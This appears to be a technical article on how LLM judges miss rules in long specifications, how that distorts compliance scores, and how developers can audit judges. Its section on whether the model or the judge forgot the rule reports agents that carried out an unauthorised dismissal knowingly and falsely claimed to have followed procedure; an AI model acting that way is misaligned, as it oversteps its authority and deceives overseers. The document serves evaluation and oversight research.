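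Chunking can also separate a statement from the context that decides whether it breaks a rule. In the start-up conversation, the code in the seventh turn violates the invented framework partly because of what the founder said about registration two turns earlier, which a chunk containing only the seventh turn would leave out. The second policy waives a rule because the chatbot names the privacy law in the first turn, so a chunk with the anonymisation advice but not that turn would appear to break the rule. Chen and colleagues' test has few such cases, because each unsafe text is short and was labelled on its own in the dataset it comes from. Their results are therefore better evidence for chunking when one passage is enough to show a violation than when the violation depends on the whole conversation.

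## How missed rules distort compliance scores

A compliance score is the share of a model's outputs that a judge passes. The judge passes any output in which it finds no violation, so an output whose violations it misses counts as compliant and raises the score.

If the judge behind OpenAI's compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking detected 80% of violations and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be 65% and 86%. The reported rates would overstate both models' compliance but still rank them correctly. The ranking can change when models break different rules.

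### How the worse model can rank first

Suppose two models each write 100 replies. Model X breaks only rules near the start of the specification, and Model Y breaks only rules near the end, which the judge applies less reliably. The judge never flags a compliant reply.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that break a rule | 12 | 18 |
| Detection rate for those rules | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Replies flagged, on average | 10.8 | 9 |
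| Reported compliance | 89.2% | 91% |
| True compliance | 88% | 82% |

Model Y ranks first although it breaks rules 50% more often, and a larger sample would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The same error can make training look successful. If a model stops breaking early rules in 12 replies but starts breaking late rules in 18, its reported compliance rises from 89.2% to 91%.

Missed rules distort the score less when each bad reply breaks several rules, as in SafePyramid. If a reply breaks two late rules and the judge has an independent 50% chance of detecting each violation, it flags the reply 75% of the time.

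### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the score. The judge flags a share *d* of the replies that break a rule and a share *f* of the others, so

observed rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

In the example, *f* is zero, so the formula divides 10.8% by 0.9 and 9% by 0.5, which recovers the true rates of 12% and 18%. If the judge also wrongly flagged 5% of compliant replies, it would flag 15.2% of Model X's replies and 13.1% of Model Y's, and the formula would still return 12% and 18%.

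*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges and adds a confidence interval.

The correction fixes the ranking only if the evaluator uses the right detection rate for each model. With a pooled detection rate of 0.7 for both, the corrected violation rates would be 15.4% for Model X and 12.9% for Model Y, and Model Y would still rank first. Using the same *d* and *f* for both models never changes their order as long as *d* is greater than *f*, because the formula subtracts the same number from both observed rates and divides both by the same positive number. A model that breaks both early and late rules has a detection rate between the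 early-rule and late-rule rates, depending on the mix. The evaluator can avoid estimating that mix by collecting a verdict on each rule and correcting each rule's violation rate separately.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the false gap to 33 points. The judge separated right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (*d* − *f* = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). The experiment did not use long specifications, so it shows how a shared correction can fail but not how often missed rules would cause that failure.

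Using separate error rates for the two models removed most of the bias in that comparison, but the small denominator made the confidence interval very wide, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The table shows how the uncertainty grows for a model that breaks a rule in 18% of 1,000 replies, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It assumes the evaluator knows *d* and *f* exactly, so real margins would be wider.

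| Detection rate | Replies flagged, on average | 95% margin on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 203 | ± 3 points |
| 50% | 131 | ± 5 points |
| 10% | 59 | ± 29 points |
| 5% | 50 | No estimate possible |

The last row is the case of a truncated rule, where *d* equals *f* and the formula divides zero by zero.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that relies more on human labels. People label a sample of the model's own outputs, and these labels give a first estimate. The method then adjusts this estimate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average verdict on all the outputs and its average on the labelled ones. As *d* approaches *f*, the fraction shrinks to zero, leaving only the human estimate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead as about 15 points.

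For a truncated rule, the evaluator would have to rely on the human labels alone. With 200 labelled replies and a true violation rate of 18%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. That may be good enough for one rule, but repeating the labelling for every rule and every new model is expensive.

### One rule per call or the whole specification

*SpecEval* gives the judge one statement from the specification at a time, with examples of replies that do and don't follow it. The judge answers true or false, and the score is the average over all test prompts. The 2025 audit used 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and the 23 Sparrow rules for Google, with 20 prompts per statement.

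Its main measure, *three-way consistency*, uses a developer's model both to write replies and to judge them against that developer's rules. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. A model that misapplies a rule could break it and then pass its own reply, which would raise this score. But averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar results, so such errors probably had little effect on the overall scores.

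An average over many rules can hide a judge's complete failure on one of them. If the judge never detected violations of one OpenAI statement, the company's score could rise by at most 1/46, or 2.2 percentage points. *SpecEval* also publishes scores for individual statements, where such a failure would be easier to notice as an unusually high score.

A short policy statement is very unlikely to be truncated, but the judge may need text from elsewhere in the specification. Under OpenAI's statement on refusals, refusals should be brief, with exceptions described in another section on risky situations. A judge that receives only the refusal statement and its examples could wrongly flag a longer, careful reply to a user in danger.

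Judges can also wrongly flag replies as violations when they have the whole rule. Under another statement, the model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. *SpecEval* found that judges gave failing scores to replies that explained how to perform CPR, and attributed the low scores to the statement's wording. The compliance score was arguably too low here, and sending the judge more of the specification might not have changed it.

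Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used the opposite design in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following an instruction exactly and giving sound business advice. For a sample of these, three judges checked replies from five OpenAI models. Each call contained the entire Model Spec, one request and one reply, and the judge explained its reasoning before answering "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

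Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of replies. This implies that both flagged about 26% of all replies, only Claude flagged another 23%, and only o3 flagged another 10%, so Claude was not simply stricter than o3.

The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the principles, not from missed rules. Some of their examples are hard to classify. In one, a user asks how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model replies with a simplified example. o3 flagged the reply because it lacked the disclaimer that the section on regulated advice requires. In the published extract of its reasoning, Claude passed the reply because it revealed nothing proprietary, and did not discuss that section. Claude may have considered the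 section and found it irrelevant, or it may have overlooked it. The disagreement alone doesn't show which happened, and even judges that agree may all have missed the same rule.

Compliance scores also depend on how evaluators combine the judges' verdicts. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' replies differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when a flag from any one judge was enough. A majority vote discards a correct flag if the other two judges miss the rule, but accepting any flag also accepts every judge's false alarms.

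### When the judged material is too long

In other evaluations, the rules are short but the work under review is too long for one call. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers by writing and running all the code themselves. Each of the 20 papers has a rubric that its authors helped write, and the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total.

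The judge grades each criterion in a separate call:

1. It ranks the files in the agent's submission by how relevant they are to the criterion.
2. The program puts the ten most relevant files into the judge's input, along with the paper, the full rubric and the criterion.
3. The judge decides whether the submission meets the criterion.
4. The program combines the results into a score, using weights that people set by hand.

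When this selection loses evidence, it tends to lower the score. Most criteria require the agent to have done something, so if the relevant code is in the eleventh file, the judge will probably mark the criterion as failed. Missing evidence has the opposite effect for a prohibition, because the judge will probably find no violation if the forbidden act is in a file it never reads. A developer who reused this design to check for prohibited behaviour would therefore tend to inflate agents' scores.

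Starace and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its decisions with human grades on five attempted reproductions. With o3-mini, it reached an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.49 for random answers, at about $66 per paper. With the larger o1, it reached 0.84 at $830. The test covers the whole procedure, so it does not show how many errors came from choosing the wrong files. Even with file selection, the judge read about 50 million tokens per paper, or roughly 120,000 per criterion.

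*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) had eight models judge whole traces, the detailed logs of everything an agent does. People had marked 841 errors in 148 traces from web research and programming tasks, and the models tried to identify each error's type and location. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the research traces and 5% on the programming traces.

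Longer traces had lower scores on every measure, though the correlations were moderate, at about −0.3 to −0.4 for most measures. The programming traces averaged over 600,000 tokens, and three models with smaller context windows received no score on that part, which the results table attributes to insufficient context. Reporting no score is more informative than counting each overlong input as a wrong answer, as Long-RewardBench does, because readers can distinguish a judge that read the trace and failed from one that could not read it.

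All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra retrieve information from long inputs much better. But the longest trace has about 7.5 million tokens, far more than a million-token window can hold. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system that condenses traces into a structured format before other agents analyse them. The paper acknowledges that the analysis depends on how well a language model does the condensing, so a violation could still be missed if the model drops a relevant detail.

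In *TRAIL*, "context handling failures" were especially hard to identify, and nearly every judge had an F1 score of zero on them. In these errors, the agent loses track of earlier information or instructions, for example by printing an entire file after being told to print at most 500 characters. There were few examples, and the judges may have detected some of these errors but put them in another category. Still, the result suggests that judges can have trouble detecting when an agent has lost track of a rule.

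### Whether the model or the judge forgot the rule

The model under test often has to follow the same long document that the judge uses to check it. A longer document can make the model break more rules and the judge detect a smaller share of the violations, and the two effects can cancel out in the compliance score. If a model breaks rules in 10% of its replies and the judge detects 90% of those violations, the judge flags 9% of replies and the compliance score is 91%. If a longer document raises violations to 18% of replies and lowers detection to 50%, the judge still flags 9% and the score stays at 91%.

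A flag is ambiguous too. The model may have forgotten a prohibition, or the judge may have forgotten the exception that permitted the reply.

A program that checks the output directly can separate these errors, because it does not read the specification and so cannot miss a rule when the document gets longer. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks for part of its benchmark, which has 707 sets of instructions taken from real agents, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements each. Code checks simple requirements, such as whether a keyword appears, and GPT-4o judges those about meaning or style. Some requirements use both. To check an abstract's minimum length, for example, GPT-4o finds the abstract and code counts the words.

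Success rates generally fell as the instructions got longer, and almost no model met every requirement when the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. GPT-4o judged compliance with some of the requirements, so its errors could have affected this result. If success rates fall just as steeply on requirements checked only by code, the tested models must be causing that drop.

Qi and colleagues also examined why models fail conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. They took the failures of four models, removed the condition so that the requirement always applied, and reran the models. In more than 30% of these cases the model then succeeded, which suggests it could follow the rule but had not recognised that the rule applied.

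A 2026 successor, *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), uses Python checks instead of a judge. It gave agents 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. Its 824 checks examine the files, emails and other records that the agent leaves behind, and 232 of them look for things the agent should not have done. In one task, an agent has to schedule exit interviews for three employees at a fictional university. The calendar starts with 283 events, so one check requires exactly 286 at the end.

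An agent passes a trial only if it passes every check. In July 2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model from another company, passed 23.5%.

The researchers also calculated scores that allow one failed check per trial. A judge that overlooked one failure in every unsuccessful trial would report these higher scores:

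| Agent | Every check passed | One failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning | 21.9% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default | 18.9% | about 41% |

GPT-5.5 ranks above the default version of Opus 4.8 under the strict rule but well below it when one failure is allowed. The order reverses because Opus had more trials with a single failure. The order of Models X and Y also reversed, but the judge would be equally lenient with GPT-5.5 and Opus.

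Truncation probably did not cause these failures, because the software passed the agents file contents of up to a megabyte without cutting them, and the agents usually found and quoted the handbook. In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one of them, it searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway. The program's verdict shows that the agent broke the rule, but someone had to read the trace to learn that the agent had not forgotten the rule.

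The agents' own reports could mislead a judge. Another handbook required laboratory results from the past six months before the agent could ask an insurer to approve treatment. The date in the file name showed that the results were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed trial ended with a similar assurance, so a judge that relied on the final report would pass many of them.

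Some rules concern the order of actions, which the final state of the files may not reveal. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays an agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of its environment. A program tests ten rules against the situation at the time of each action, so it can detect that an agent acted before completing a required check, even if the agent completed the check later.

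Running a judge on outputs that a program has already checked helps separate the model's errors from the judge's. If the judge passes an output in which the program found a violation, the model broke the rule and the judge missed it, while a judge that flags an output the program found clean is probably wrong. By this measure, the judge in *When Instructions Multiply* detected at most 44% of the answers that broke an instruction.

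Programs can make mistakes too, and they cannot easily check rules about tone or good judgement. They also test only the rules that someone wrote a check for. A *HANDBOOK.md* task has about 13 checks on average, while a handbook can exceed 100 pages, so an agent can break many of its rules without losing marks.

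## How to test whether a judge applies the whole specification

A developer can look for missing and unused rules with six tests, listed here from least to most effort. Each test should use inputs of realistic length and run them through the same application and server, with the same settings, as real traffic, because calling the model directly bypasses the software most likely to cut the text.

### Count the tokens

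Most servers report how many input tokens they processed in each call. The developer can compare that figure with their own count of the instructions, specification and content, made with the judge's tokenizer. The server's count is normally slightly higher because it includes a few formatting tokens, but a shortfall of hundreds suggests that text is missing. The developer needs to count from the original files, because if the application has already trimmed them, the two figures will match despite the missing text. Some APIs list tokens reused from earlier calls separately, and an intact input will look short if those are left out of the total.

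Another way is to lengthen the content step by step. If the reported count stops rising, the input has reached a limit.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, describe a case where a token count would have helped. On 543 test conversations, they ran LPG, a small guard model that reads written policies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random violation above a random compliant text, so guessing gives 0.5. LPG scored 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy for an unrelated case and 0.913 with no policy at all. They attribute this mostly to LPG's 1,024-token window, where the policy displaced part of the conversation.

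A token count doesn't identify the missing text or show how the judge uses the rest.

### Ask for markers back

The developer puts a different random code at the start, middle and end of the specification, then asks the judge to list the codes instead of giving a verdict. The codes should be random because a model could guess a missing item in a sequence such as A1, A2, A3. The request should appear at both ends of the input in case a cut removes one copy. With a code after every rule, the developer can locate a cut to within one rule.

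A few calls with the longest realistic input are usually enough, since a fixed limit removes the same text every time. If a code is missing from the judge's answer but the token count is right, the model probably overlooked it.

A judge can return every code and still fail to apply the rules next to them. Similarly, the model that Du and colleagues tested could recite problems that it then failed to solve. A summary may also keep a code but drop the exception beside it.

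### Plant violations of every rule

For each rule, the developer writes several texts that break it, and a compliant version of each text that changes only enough to remove the violation. The judge assesses all of them, and the developer plots each rule's detection rate against its position in the specification. Rates near zero for several neighbouring rules suggest truncation, and a dip in the middle of the specification suggests position bias. A single low rate more likely comes from the rule's wording or a conflict with another rule.

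Each faulty record needs a correct twin because a judge that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 verified records of AI agents working with patient files and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. In some, the agent failed to check a laboratory test before placing an order. Six judges assessed the faulty and correct versions separately. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. If an error had left the answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty records no more often than the correct ones. The detection rate alone would have suggested that they caught about half of these errors.

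When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the data it received, false alarms fell to 7%. For the errors that left the answer unchanged, the detection rate was then 81 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, to check whether the judges reacted to the editing itself.

The planted errors also exposed a fault in the benchmark's own grading program, which passed all 38 records with a skipped laboratory test.

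The number of tests depends on what the developer wants to learn. The 95% margin of error on a detection rate *d* from *n* planted violations is about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

With 100 planted violations and a detection rate of 80%, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. With ten, it is about 25. Comparing two positions takes more tests as the difference gets smaller. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level:

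| Detection rates at the two positions | Tests needed at each position |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 32 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 |

Finding a rule that the judge never applies takes far fewer tests. Ten per rule are enough, because a judge that detected 80% of violations would miss ten in a row only about once in ten million attempts. Pooling ten neighbouring rules then gives 100 tests for that part of the specification.

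### Shuffle the rules

A dip in the middle could also mean that the middle rules are harder to apply. To separate the two explanations, the developer moves the rules and reruns the same texts. Moving the first third of the rules to the end puts every rule in a different third, whereas reversing the list leaves the middle rules in the middle. Exceptions should move with their rules, and a specification that ranks rules by their order needs explicit priorities before the developer reorders it.

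Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges identical inputs several times and found that 0.7% to 6.8% of paired verdicts differed, depending on the judge. They then reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4 mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, which would have made it look like the least stable judge without the repeated runs. Most of those changes were ordinary variation between runs, and the remaining 1.1 points were not statistically significant.

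Moving exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front had a larger effect. Beyond the normal variation, it changed 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and more than 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no such effect.

Smaller models can be much more sensitive to order. In *LPG*, which introduced the guard model of that name, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) reordered the policies given to four other models. Depending on the model, an average of 66% to 89% of verdicts stayed the same. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while GuardReasoner-3B's rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, so the original order is not always best.

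Order also affects judges that give scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories and summaries on four or six criteria at once. A criterion's place in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. In a separate experiment with one criterion, they varied the order of the score descriptions in the prompt. Averaging over several orders instead of using one fixed order changed the top-ranked reply for 15% to 41% of prompts. In RLAIF, this could alter which reply the model learns to imitate.

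A judge that ignores the specification altogether will pass a shuffle test, because its verdicts don't depend on the rules in any order.

### Delete or reverse a rule

To test whether verdicts depend on a rule, the developer deletes only that rule and reruns the planted violations of it. If the judge flags them as often as before, it was not relying on the rule's text. The rule may never have reached the judge, or the judge may have ignored it. The judge may also flag such content by its own standards or under another rule.

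Li and colleagues ran this test by removing the violated rule from the policy, which made previously unsafe texts permissible. Qwen3-4B then returned "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

Sadhu and colleagues repeated the test on LPG with 182 texts it had flagged. Deleting the violated rule changed 44.5% of the verdicts. Replacing it with a rule that permitted the same conduct changed only 7.1%. This suggests LPG responds more to whether there is a rule on the topic than to what the rule allows. Reordering the policies left 92.5% of its verdicts unchanged, so it would have done well on a shuffle test.

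Swapping a rule for its opposite is also useful when the judge would flag the content even without the rule. But if every prohibition in the test set leads to a violation and every permission to a pass, a judge can succeed by noticing whether the rule sounds strict. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this by combining two rules with two situations. In one set, the first rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The bank applies simplified checks to a dormant personal account in one situation and a dormant institutional account in the other, each holding $2,500. Only the check on the personal account violates the first rule, and only the check on the institutional account violates the second.

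Guessing gets all four verdicts in a set right 6.25% of the time. LPG did so for 1% of sets, and Llama-3.1-8B for none when it had to answer in one token. When Llama reasoned step by step, it got all four right in about three-quarters of a smaller sample of sets. The failure therefore seems to come partly from answering without reasoning, and it may not apply to larger judges. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, their five judges changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

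Developers should repeat this test whenever they edit a rule. *Jev-Guard* (2026) shortened a data storage limit from 90 days to 30 without retraining the guard, which should have turned six permitted actions into violations. One of the guard's two outputs changed correctly for all six actions, but the other still labelled them compliant, so a test has to check the output that the surrounding program uses.

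### Compare per-rule verdicts and human labels

The last test compares the judge's verdicts on the same texts when it is given the whole policy and when it is given one rule at a time. If the judge applies a rule when given it alone but misses it in the full list, the cause is probably the list's length or the other rules in it.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) made this comparison on medical conversations with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference. The figure for whole conversations is so low mostly because small differences add up over the list of criteria.

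The per-rule verdict can be wrong, since asking about each rule separately can remove useful context. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a judge rated explanations of why a request had been denied. Its quality rating was better at identifying the explanations with workable advice when the question followed related ones (AUROC 0.94) than when it was the only question in the call (0.89).

Human labels are the most expensive evidence, but they show which verdict is right. People label a sample of real texts, and the developer calculates the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately for short, medium and long inputs. The developer can also use these rates to correct compliance scores. If detection falls as inputs get longer, the developer should check whether human labellers disagree more on long texts, since those texts may be harder to judge.

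A single accuracy figure can hide a change in the kinds of errors a judge makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers as correct or incorrect. More detailed prompts barely affected accuracy, but the share of errors in which a wrong answer was marked correct fell by 28.9 percentage points. They also cite an analysis that found fewer than 8% of language-generation studies using a model as judge had validated it against people.

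If 1% of texts break a rule, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten violations, too few to compare detection rates across text lengths. Labelling extra texts that the judge flagged finds more violations, but the developer must also label a random sample of texts the judge passed and weight the two groups by their share of real traffic. Otherwise the detection rate will look too high.

### A worked audit of 30 rules

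Suppose a developer audits the judge from the earlier example, with its 30 rules and 3,000-token transcripts. The full input is 9,300 tokens, but the server reports 7,168. When asked for the marker codes, the judge returns the middle and end codes but not the first. The developer concludes that the server is cutting the start of the input and switches to a larger context window. The server then reports all 9,300 tokens, and the judge returns every code.

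Next, for each rule, the developer writes ten transcripts that violate it and ten matching transcripts that comply, placing the violations at different points. The table gives invented results for the 300 violations. In the shuffled version, rules 11–20 come first, then 21–30, then 1–10.

| Planted violations of | Original order | Shuffled | Rule deleted | Rule judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
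| Rules 1–10, except 4 | 81 of 90 | 80 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 83 of 90 |
| Rule 4, on threats | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rules 11–20, except 17 | 62 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Rule 17 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rules 21–30 | 88 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

A second run in the original order changes six of the 300 verdicts, so most of the larger differences are not random variation.

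The judge is biased against rules in the middle of the specification. Its detection rate for most of rules 11–20 rises from 69% to 90% when they move to the start, and its rate for rules 21–30 falls from 88% to 64% when they move to the middle.

Moving Rule 17 barely helps, but the judge applies it well when it is the only rule, so another rule is probably interfering. The developer can look for a conflicting exception, or remove half of the other 29 rules, check whether the judge then applies Rule 17, and keep halving the candidates. If a single rule is responsible, this finds it in about five rounds.

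The judge still flags nine of the ten threats after the developer deletes rule 4, so its perfect score on that rule is weak evidence that it uses the rule's text. This is harmless until someone edits rule 4, for instance to allow threats in fiction, because the judge may ignore the change. The developer should test the edited rule before relying on it.

The judge flags 9 of the 300 compliant twins when it applies the whole policy at once and 24 when it applies each rule separately. The separate checks would find more violations but raise the false-alarm rate from 3% to 8%.

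A single rule can score low by chance. If the judge detected 80% of violations of every rule, about one rule in 30 would still score five out of ten or lower. The developer should write more tests for a low-scoring rule before rewriting it.

The audit takes 2,100 calls and about 16 million input tokens, including the repeated run. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, that is about $160. Writing and checking 600 test texts would probably cost more.

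### Whether planted violations are too easy

People who write a test violation of a known rule tend to make it obvious, often by using the rule's own words. Real violations may be brief, ambiguous or deliberately disguised.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gives some support to this objection. It planted false claims in source material, had models write answers from it, and asked judges to find the errors. The judges caught 84.6% of the errors when the answer repeated only the false claim, but 66.7% when it gave both the false and true versions. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 135 verdicts.

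A high score also doesn't prove that a judge compared the rule with the text, because a judge can predict the labels in some test sets without doing so. Sadhu and colleagues found that simple word-counting programs could predict the labels in four of seven public compliance benchmarks. On one of them, DynaBench, a program that read only the conversations reached an AUROC of 0.982. In SafePyramid, the text of a rule alone predicts fairly well whether the answer key lists it as broken.

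Planted errors can be hard to detect, however. *EngTrace* (2025) put 60 conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated formula, into correct engineering solutions without changing any numbers. None of the four judges identified more than about a third of the mistakes.

A low detection rate on easy cases is strong evidence of a problem, but a high rate is only weak evidence that the judge applies the whole specification. Comparing detection rates across positions is more reliable because each condition uses the same texts. But if the texts are so easy that the judge catches 99% of violations at every position, the comparison can miss a position bias that affects subtler violations.

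Developers can make the tests more realistic by adding violations that human reviewers found in real traffic and by rewriting planted violations without the policy's vocabulary. They also need to check that the rewritten texts still break the rule. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did a similar check in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. After editing pairs of replies to test judges for bias, they used a strong model to discard any pair in which the edits had changed which reply was better.

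### Whether the cited rule affected the verdict

Asking the judge to name the rule behind each verdict is not a reliable substitute for these tests, though it seems easier. The judge may reach a verdict for one reason and then write a plausible explanation based on another.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by attaching irrelevant labels to pairs of replies, dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025. Swapping the labels on factual answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first reply by 30 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. For creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) had reported the same pattern in two models.

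Two of the six judges in the 2026 study often mentioned the dates on factual answers, Gemma 3 in 46% of explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. These figures may not apply to a current judge that cites a specification, because all six models are at least a generation old and the labels were not rules.

LPG correctly identified the position of the violated rule 91% to 95% of the time, but seldom changed its verdict when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that rule with its opposite. A correct citation shows that the model can match a rule to a text, which is useful for finding the relevant passage, but not that the verdict depends on the rule's content.

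A second judge is a poor check on such explanations. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, three judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a correctness score of 4 or 5 out of 5, but the scores were almost unrelated to whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

Having the judge record its evidence before scoring may help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges write notes with quotations on each criterion, then score the texts from those notes without changing the notes. Misleading labels influenced the verdicts and explanations less than when judges chose first and explained afterwards. The judge still selects which evidence to write down, so it can leave out a rule. A developer can test for this by deleting the cited rule and running the judge again.

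## How to prevent rules from being missed

In the audit of 30 rules, a larger context window restored the text that the server had cut, but the judge still missed violations of the middle rules and of rule 17. Truncation is easier to prevent, because a program can count tokens before it calls the judge. To keep the judge from missing rules that were not cut, a developer has to change how it receives them, which usually costs more and can cause new errors.

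### Errors, token budgets and unjudged texts

The program that calls the judge should return an error when an input exceeds the limit. The error has to reach a person or trigger a fallback, such as a judge with a larger window.

A developer can use a token budget to set in advance which text may be shortened. In the earlier example, reserving room for the answer, the instructions and all 30 rules leaves 868 of the judge's 8,192 tokens for the transcript. A 3,000-token transcript then needs four calls, which each include all 30 rules and together use 28,200 input tokens. Splitting the transcript has the drawbacks of chunking, but no rule is lost. The developer should also check the budget whenever the specification changes, to catch a version that is too long before release.

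Some texts will still get no verdict, and the software has to record them as unjudged. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate that decided whether new software could be released. One part should have run two checks for false alarms but ran neither, because nobody had set up a database the checks needed. Another part ran six of its eight checks. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and approved the release. This went on for about two weeks.

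Jeon added a third outcome, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate also began comparing the number of completed checks with the number in the test definitions, and the next build failed. This is one developer's account of an unnamed system, but any program that passes a text when it counts zero violations can make the same mistake. Jeon recommends testing such a program with an input on which every check fails to run.

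Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 replies, of which 100 are too long to judge, and the judge flags 45 of the other 900. The evaluator should report 95% compliance among the 900 judged replies, with 100 unjudged. Depending on those 100, the rate for the whole set could be from 85.5% to 95.5%, even if the judge made no mistakes. In RLAIF, giving full marks to unjudged replies rewards the model for writing replies that are too long to judge.

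A developer can also check for missed rules within a single verdict by having the judge return an answer for each rule's identifier and using a program to compare those identifiers with the ones in the original specification. The software in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did this and found one reply with a missing judgment and another with a duplicate. The identifiers should appear only beside the rules, because if the output instructions also list them, a judge can return an answer for a rule whose text it never received.

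### The cost of asking about one rule at a time

Judging each rule separately prevents the judge from skipping a rule in a long list, but the judge has to reread the transcript for every rule. With *K* rules of *R* tokens each and a transcript of *T* tokens, the judge reads *KR* + *T* tokens if it gets the whole policy at once and *K*(*R* + *T*) if it gets one rule at a time. For 30 rules of 200 tokens and a 3,000-token transcript, that is 9,000 tokens for the whole policy and 96,000 for separate rules, not counting the instructions. At $10 per million input tokens, these cost 9 cents and 96 cents per transcript.

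Many providers charge less for text at the start of an input if they have recently processed the same text. The last column counts tokens *cached* in this way at an assumed tenth of the normal price. It also assumes that the policy is already cached because the judge has processed it with earlier transcripts.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | 1 | 9,000 | 3,600 |
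| Five rules per call | 6 | 24,000 | 10,500 |
| One rule per call | 30 | 96,000 | 17,700 |
| One rule per call, with the whole policy visible | 30 | 270,000 | 29,700 |

Judging each rule separately costs about eleven times as much as judging the whole policy at once, or about five times as much with caching. The developer gets this saving only by putting the transcript before the rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* put the criterion first, so almost every per-criterion call to one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was billed at full price for the text under review.

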